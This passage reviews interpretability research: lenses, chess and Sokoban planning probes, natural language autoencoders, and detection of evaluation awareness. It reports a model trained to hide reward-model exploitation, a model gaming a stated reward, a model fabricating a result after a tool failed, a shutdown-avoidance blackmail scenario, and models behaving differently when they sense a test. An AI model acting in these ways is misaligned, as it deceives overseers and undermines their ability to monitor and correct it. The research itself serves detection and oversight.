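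A lens can also show a word either because the model is about to say it or because the model is using the concept to avoid saying it. In one experiment, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or a different one, depending on the task. Removing the "France" direction in the lower middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake when the task was to avoid it. Removing the direction in higher layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

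### How much of an activation the lens can name

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all vectors that can be made by adding together a few lens directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The part of the model's activations that lies in J-space accounts for at most about 10% of their variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

The J-space matters more for some tasks than that share suggests. The researchers took vectors representing whole concepts and split each into its J-space part, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then used each part to try to change which item the model said it was thinking of, with both changes scaled to the same size. The J-space part put the new item among the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. On two-step questions, the success rates were 61% and 28%,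 and the remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped its change from re-entering the J-space in later layers. These tasks all require the model to name or reason about a concept, so the results provide little evidence about how it keeps track of line length or grammar.

The lens has a direction only for single tokens, so a concept like "photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot". To name longer words, Gurnee and colleagues developed a template lens. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word $w$ without using it, and averaged the activations at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$. The word's direction is

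$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the passages for all words, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This lens can name "photosynthesis", and swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, researchers have to choose the vocabulary in advance, and because the passages all come just before the word, the template lens sometimes skips to the final answer as the tuned lens does.

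Another version, the oracle lens, trains a model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to the activation. At most positions, the phrases resemble the text about to come, but at punctuation and line breaks they more often describe the situation. In one example of faulty code, the model was about to write an ordinary line, but the oracle lens produced a phrase about the bug, which was deleting keys during iteration. Phrases like these could reveal content that matters later, but the method needs two additional trained models, and the phrases explain only about 31% of the variance in the rescaled activations.

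In roughly the first third of the layers, none of the lenses gives a meaningful reading. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. The difference matters for plans because keys and values from low layers are available to almost the whole network at later positions. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui could change an upcoming rhyme by replacing the early-layer state at the last word of the previous line.

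### Does the lens distinguish now from later?

The average behind the lens combines effects on the present token with effects on later ones. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions with $j \ge i$, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. Later effects don't necessarily dominate the average, though, because the residual stream carries a vector directly through the layers at its own position. Each same-position pair can therefore contribute much more than a pair of distant positions.

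Suppose one direction raises the score of "Austin" by 2 at the present position and by nothing later, while another raises it by nothing now and by a total of 2 later. Both contribute equally to the average, so the lens can't distinguish them. A researcher can compare the lens with the model's next-token probabilities. If "Austin" ranks high in the lens at "Texas" but is very unlikely to be the next word, it is a reasonable candidate for a delayed effect. Confirming that effect would require intervening at "Texas" alone and measuring what changes at later words.

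Averaging over texts also loses information. If a direction raises the later score of "Austin" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens would not detect it. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate what a model is generally disposed to say from what it is doing in one context, but this could hide a plan with an unusual, context-specific use. Because the texts are short, the average also includes no effects more than 127 tokens ahead. The lens might still detect a goal that matters thousands of tokens later, but only if the model represents the goal along a direction that also affects nearby words.

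In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues compare the standard lens with two others, one built only from effects on the present token ($j = i$, with attention between positions switched off) and one built only from effects on later tokens ($j > i$). They describe the results as fairly consistent, both for finding intermediate words and for the effect of removing them. If the present-token lens finds much the same words, including effects on later tokens can't be the main reason the method works. More likely, it works because models use similar directions for a word whether they will say it immediately or later. In some of the averaged texts, that direction makes the model say the word immediately, which is enough for the lens to learn it.

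This makes it easier to find stored words but doesn't help determine when those words take effect. The comparison also used single-word concepts, many of which the model needed for its next token, so it is a weak test for information that models use only at later positions.

In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, interprets the appendix differently. He thinks the present-only versions are only slightly better than the logit lens, and that the rest of the improvement comes from including later tokens. His example is similar to Austin at "Texas". When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", which is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come up soon, so a lens that includes later tokens should find it more easily.

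Nanda also reports an observation by Gurnee and colleagues that the present-only lens looks better than the logit lens before the last layers, such as in the upper middle ones. Any such advantage would barely affect the test results, because a word counts as found if it appears at any layer, and the logit lens often finds it at a later one. To decide between the two interpretations, researchers could compare the present-only and later-only lenses on states that patching has already shown to affect later words but not the next one.

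### Replications and failures

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged their lens over 25 texts, far fewer than 1,000, but Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten were enough to beat the older lenses. They found the block-like grouping of layers, though less cleanly, and had moderate success with concepts they told the model to hold in mind. Tests with several languages and with misspelt words also worked.

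The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed in Qwen. Nanda suggests that the model may be less capable or that the team may have made a mistake. Other open models also differ in whether and where they store a rhyme, so the poetry result in Sonnet 4.5 shouldn't count as a general finding yet. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions. These swaps therefore don't show that Qwen computed the answer from the intermediate word.

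The team also found that after an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line", the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" at the line break, followed shortly by "song" or "poem". The original study hadn't reported this. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay. Steering at any single position had no effect, so if the tokens do matter, the model doesn't seem to rely on one stored copy.

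*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, reports that a newly fitted lens beat the logit lens on all six of the original test sets. On misspelt words, for example, it scored 0.781 and the logit lens scored 0.432, where 1 would mean always ranking the right word first.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the clearest negative result. It compares how well the Jacobian lens and the logit lens recover the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved its typical rank for the right word in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it was still far behind the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst at predicting the next token, so these results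 don't contradict theirs.

A second test in the same study is more relevant, because it scores the lenses on tokens up to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats of log-probability in GPT-2 small and 5 to 7 in GPT-2 medium. These differences are very large, and the lens's supporters can't dismiss them by saying that it isn't meant to predict the next word. But the test scores the lenses on the exact word at an exact distance, and models don't plan most of the upcoming words in ordinary text. It also doesn't test the original claim that the lens finds unspoken intermediate words. According to the study, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and models this small may have few such intermediate words to find.

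In a comment on LessWrong's republication of Nanda's commentary, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a reader describes a test with criteria fixed in advance. The reader used the lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a baseline that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set, so the lens had not clearly detected anything beyond what the text already showed.

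## What do game-playing networks show, where the plan can be checked?

If a lens shows a word that never appears in the text, researchers can't easily tell whether the model dropped a plan or the lens was wrong. Games make such readings easier to check. In a chess puzzle, only one line of play clearly wins, so researchers can compare a claimed future move with the solution. Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, has no chance and no opponent, so researchers can read a network's plan early in a level and compare it with the moves the network then makes. The Sokoban check uses the network's own behaviour, whereas a chess solution is the best line of play whether or not the network follows it.

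### Look-ahead within one pass over a chessboard

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It is a 15-layer transformer that uses the 64 squares in place of tokens, and any square can attend to any other.

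"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for these. It also removed the ones Leela got wrong, because there was no reason to expect the network to represent the correct line. About 22,500 remained. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, because each player's turn counts separately.

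For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations at one square from the run on the altered board into the run on the original. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than that one, the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

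One head in layer 12 often attends from the first move's destination to the third's. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, they stopped the rook heads from reading the rook's future square, except to link it to the square the rook came from. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is good evidence that the network uses what a piece could do after a move it has not yet made.

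Their probe has the same form as an attention score. If $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the destinations of the first and third moves and $h_y$ is the state at square $y$, it computes

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

with learned matrices $U$ and $V$ and a constant $c$. Its accuracy reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. The selection of puzzles does limit the result. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, usually to take a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the rest.

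### How far ahead Leela looks, and when it ignores the answer

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were only slightly better than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's destination had a small effect, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

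The layer-12 head had its strongest effect in positions where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. It responded to this pattern at moves one to three, three to five and five to seven. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Probes could decode the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear direct effect.

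Cruz then selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave similar probabilities to two first moves. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which suggests that Leela represents both continuations. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's MLP and attention layers with sparse features. Their paper, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also describes Leela's reasoning as parallel.

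None of this shows that Leela works through a line move by move. Cruz acknowledges that Leela may be doing sophisticated pattern matching, and a head that responds to the same pattern of captures at different depths is consistent with either explanation. Either way, the network represents a future move and uses it.

A network can represent the correct future move and still output the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela and collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention weight still made the correct move less likely. In 63.4% of cases, the network still had the right answer after its last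 attention step, so the final MLP must have changed it to a wrong one.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe moves, since 87.3% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When they steered Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of puzzles, the same steering let Leela solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover answers the network had already found. Still, the original puzzles show that a plan found inside a network can be correct and affect the output without determining it.

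Leela's look-ahead, however, shapes its next output, so it isn't a delayed effect. The third move matters because it makes the first move good or bad, so a complete explanation of the next output would include it. Backward planning is similar, since a planned rhyme changes the words before it. Leela also doesn't keep its plan between turns. The version in these patching experiments receives only the current board as input, so its computation about the third move can influence later turns only through the move it plays. Similarly, a language model's final layer can influence later positions only through the written token.

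### A plan that lasts from move to move

In the game Sokoban, players can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the research concerns a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which pushes four boxes around a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. It has three layers, runs them three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. Each layer keeps a vector for every square. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning program or model of the game.

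In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. A probe that read only the network's activation vector at that square did far better than one that read the visible board. Together, the predictions form paths between boxes and targets. Early in a level, these paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some change when the obvious route turns out to be blocked.

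To test whether the network follows these paths, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with two such routes for a box. Left alone, the network takes the short route. They changed the state $g_{x,y}$ at chosen squares by adding a probe's vector $w_k$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Researchers added the vector for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for that route's direction. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels, and the box took it in 80.6%. With vectors of similar size from random probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

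The experimenters repeated the "never" change at every step, so their experiment shows that the network uses the plan, but it doesn't show whether an altered plan would last. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that when the interventions stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

The same study compared how well several probes predict behaviour with how well they can change it. The table gives percentages for difficult levels. In the last column, an intervention counts as successful if any of the alternatives tried had the intended effect.

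| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. The probe for the next box predicted behaviour fairly well but gave the researchers little control over it.

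The network's plan improves when it has extra time before acting. When Bush and colleagues kept the player still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate. In the 2024 study, waiting for six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, largely by preventing pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. The network also sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plans are worse than usual at the start of these circles and improve faster than usual during them. Making the network wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

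Rising accuracy is a slightly ambiguous measure of planning, because the probe's score depends on what the network eventually does. A reading scored as wrong may have accurately reflected a plan that the network later dropped. In one level, the box probe first showed a plausible route for the fourth box, but the network took another.

### Keeping a later push apart from the next move

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. The vector at each square has 32 entries per layer, and a channel is the same entry taken across all squares. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which show where boxes or the player will go. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right.

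Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the player's channels changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of trials, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

The network extends paths with plan-extension kernels, which are small sets of weights connecting neighbouring squares. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right. Another kernel extends the path backwards from the target. Weaker kernels pass activity into a channel for a different direction, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. Walls produce negative values, and the kernels carry these back along a blocked path, weakening it until another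 path can replace it.

This account also explained why the network failed on levels much larger than those in training, where the activity faded before the path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 increased the largest zig-zag levels the network could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25.

The closest match to a delayed effect occurs when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will go right and the other will later go down. Short-term channels, which cover about ten steps, compete, so "right" suppresses "down" at that square. Meanwhile, a long-term channel stores "down". Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and "down" enters the short-term channel. The network therefore stores a specific future push without letting it affect the next action. Taufeeque and colleagues infer this from average activity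 and from the inputs to the short-term channel. A more direct test would erase only the stored "down" and check that the next move stays the same while the later push changes. The four other networks the team trained also had long-term and short-term channels.

The 2025 study describes paths that compete through the strength of their own activity, so the network seems to compare them. In 2024, the researchers had looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't choose between competing plans. The later account suggests that the value probe missed the comparison because it takes a different form.

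### From the board to the text

The three kinds of network store future steps differently, which affects how far the results carry over.

| | Leela | Sokoban network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries over to the next output | The new board | The recurrent state and the new board | The key-value cache and the text |
| Can the network revise stored content? | It starts again each time | Yes, at every step | It can only add new entries |
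| Where would a plan be? | At the squares of future moves | At the squares of future moves | At positions that vary between models and tasks |
| What can researchers check it against? | The puzzle's solution | The network's later moves | The later text, which could often have continued in many ways |

The board's squares make a plan much easier to find, because researchers know where a future move should appear. A planned rhyme has no such fixed place. The Sokoban network can also erase a push once it has made it, whereas a language model can only write a new plan at a later position and rely on that one instead. A researcher might therefore find an abandoned plan still in the language model's cache.

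The last layer of the Sokoban network feeds back into the first, so the network can keep refining one plan at the same squares. A standard language model has no such loop and gets more computation only by adding tokens. The Sokoban results therefore don't show that a language model can improve a hidden plan over many steps.

Nainani and colleagues object that the evidence from games is specific to each task and tied to a fixed distance ahead. The first point is fair. The second fits the chess experiments better than the Sokoban ones, where probes predict the next push from a square no matter how many moves away it is.

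The lessons about method carry over to language models more easily. In chess, probes can decode the opponent's moves, but patching the corresponding activations has no clear effect. *Where's the Plan?* found the same for rhymes at the line break in some language models. Leela's overturned solutions also have a parallel in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite work in which late layers replaced a correct answer from the middle layers when the prompt included false examples.

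Researchers can also give a language model a game with known answers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a navigation task and tries to decode the model's whole route, as well as its next action, from one set of activations. The decoder predicts all the steps at once, because a step-by-step decoder could infer later steps from its earlier guesses. It gets credit for the first $N$ steps only if all of them are right. This is a stricter test than predicting one later token, but it needs a definite list of correct steps, which a plan for an essay or a negotiation doesn't have.

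## Can these methods find goals and beliefs that last through a conversation?

A goal that lasts through a conversation usually has no set solution, as a chess puzzle does, and no set place where it must appear, as a couplet's rhyme does. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. It learned to exploit biases that reward models supposedly share, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes, and after listing some law schools it reminded the user to call 911 if they ever witnessed a crime. A reader couldn't identify the model's aim from any single word in these answers.

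An attribution graph explains a single output, such as the word "chocolate" in a recipe. Tracing a whole behaviour helps only if the researcher already knows which behaviours belong together. Patching needs two prompts that differ only in the model's goal, and a later outcome to measure. The influence of a goal or belief may also be spread over many positions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) followed the effects of interventions through freely written reasoning and found that question tokens and filler tokens carried a substantial part of those effects. Researchers who examine only the meaningful words of a response could miss that part.

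The lack of ground truth is a bigger obstacle. A transcript shows whether a line ends in "rabbit", but not whether the model thought the conversation was a test. The model's own remarks are a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, but it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

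Researchers can use a probe to look for such a belief, but only if they have thought of it in advance. To find goals they don't suspect, they want a method that describes an activation in ordinary language without a hint about what to look for.

### From an activation to a description

Several earlier methods made partial progress. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe it. Pochinkov (2025) worked on decoding upcoming paragraphs from activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it believes it is being tested. Training one requires activations for which researchers already know the answers, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer.

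The natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Write $h$ for the activation, scaled to length one, $z$ for the description, and $V$ and $R$ for the two networks. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

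$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty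 kept the verbaliser close to its initial style.

The instructions for these summaries were to identify which features a model would use to predict the text that comes next. They allowed for longer-range expectations, but this focus on prediction may still favour information about the next few words over information that matters much later.

The two networks could also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that human readers can't see. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

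### Editing the description to change the rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave a steering direction, which they added at the line break only:

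$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some outputs were garbled. In one clean case, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Both lines start with the same five words, so the change must have reached the later words through attention.

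A stricter version replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA worked at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering might have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt showed Opus 4.6 a reward function that favours even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token in the system prompt and steered at that token. Odd answers became more common, more so than with a random vector.

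The text between that token and the answer was fixed, so this is a delayed effect, and it involves a belief about the situation rather than a word. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false details, which researchers call confabulation. For the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. False claims about the text are easy to catch, but a false claim about the model's goals could look just as plausible, and there would be no text to check it against.

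Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model check the claims in the NLA's descriptions of ordinary text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

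In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant with more training, though one might have expected training to remove them. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, an index that combined unsupported claims and writing defects rose, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96.

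They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The preceding text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. But a second language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of real information, even though their individual claims are unreliable.

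The 76% to 93% figure probably overstates the problem for anyone looking for plans, because the judge compared each claim only with the text before the activation. A correct claim that the model was going to end the line with "rabbit" could count as unsupported, since "rabbit" hadn't appeared yet.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the objective. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description $z$, the smallest loss any reconstructor can reach is

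$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, which still average to zero. The loss stays at 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement. In the alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise, so ruling out north and south helps. In all three models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation.

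Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more basic objection. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. In all 320 comparisons, a description matched its activation better than descriptions from other conversations did. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in each description to make it false. Across 35 comparisons, the original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with guessing. All the altered claims concerned the conversation's content, not the model's goals.

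Rewarding true claims directly helps to some extent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward correct claims about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it for only the last 50 rounds made them considerably more accurate. They then did little worse on other measures, except at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected. But the language model could check only claims about the text, so the descriptions may not have become more accurate about goals.

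A lasting goal should be easier to find than a planned word because it should show up at many tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of different widths before describing them. In one test, a set of models kept a word secret. Descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the reply, and wider windows made it harder to find. In another test, the model made up a result after a tool failed. Descriptions were about equally likely to mention this anywhere in the made-up passage, and wider windows helped until they extended beyond the passage. Describing every token takes too much compute to be practical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and averaging reduces the compute needed.

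### What a model infers about its user

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. In five such transcripts, covering five languages, the descriptions kept mentioning the language that the model later used and hardly ever mentioned others.

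Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that faulty training examples had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language, and then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is one of the best results for NLAs, because their descriptions led to a prediction that independent evidence confirmed. The result doesn't prove that the early representation of Russian caused the later switch, since the faulty examples could have produced both. In the same transcript, the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation tends to promote now or later, showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka".

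Models may also infer things about a writer that they can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The model had encoded these facts about the writer, but the experiment doesn't show that they affect what it writes.

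Okamoto and Sarti (2026) examined that second step in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides in 28 conversations about planning research. Each speaker was a school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, and none stated their credentials. Just before each reply, they used a linear probe to identify the partner's level. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (25%) by layer 40.

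For the causal test, they took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's level and added the difference between the two activations at one layer. They then measured how far a probe at the last layer moved towards the other level:

$$E(L) = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's confidence in the level the researchers tried to insert, and $E = 1$ means the whole difference reached the last layer. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where the level was easiest to read, and 0.86 at layer 36.

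Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the early representation has no causal role and that the model begins to use the partner's level only around the middle of the network. But the null result at layer 8 could also be explained by the patch changing only the position just before the reply. The conversation itself was intact, so attention heads in later layers could look up the original partner's level again. The Texas sentence allows the same kind of second lookup. The final probe is also a weak measure, because the partner's level was hard to read in the later layers. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but they barely changed the next-token probabilities overall, with a divergence of about $10^{-8}$.

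More importantly, Okamoto and Sarti patched and measured at the same token position, so the gap they found is between layers and doesn't show whether the representation has an effect at later positions. A representation at layer 8 that does nothing at its own position might still affect the output a hundred tokens later through attention. A representation could also affect the current word but no later ones, if the model works out the partner's level afresh for each word. To find out, researchers would have to change the representation at the partner's messages and see whether later replies become simpler or more technical.

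### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, often does not appear in the model's written responses. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes distinguished tests from real use in every model examined, while at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it recognised a test.

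Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test awareness in Opus 4.6 by generating NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response. They counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing tests.

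These numbers are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how strongly or how often the model believed anything. Sampling more tokens would raise every rate. The NLA also missed clear cases. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes wrote that this looked like a test. The NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model wrote about it, and its descriptions didn't mention a test even right next to such a statement. Either the model did not represent the belief continuously, or the NLA failed to pick it up.

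To check that the measurements followed the model's belief, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real use. A chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested also moved the measurements in the expected direction. Neither check fully separates a belief about the situation from simply recognising what exam questions look like.

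*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated these checks with the Jacobian lens. Its score was the lens's log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. The more realistic prompts lowered the score on all eleven tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The score also agreed fairly well with the NLA. At the start of the model's turns, positions that the NLA had flagged scored higher than unflagged ones in 85% of comparisons. The two methods work so differently that they are unlikely to produce the same false details, though both could still be wrong.

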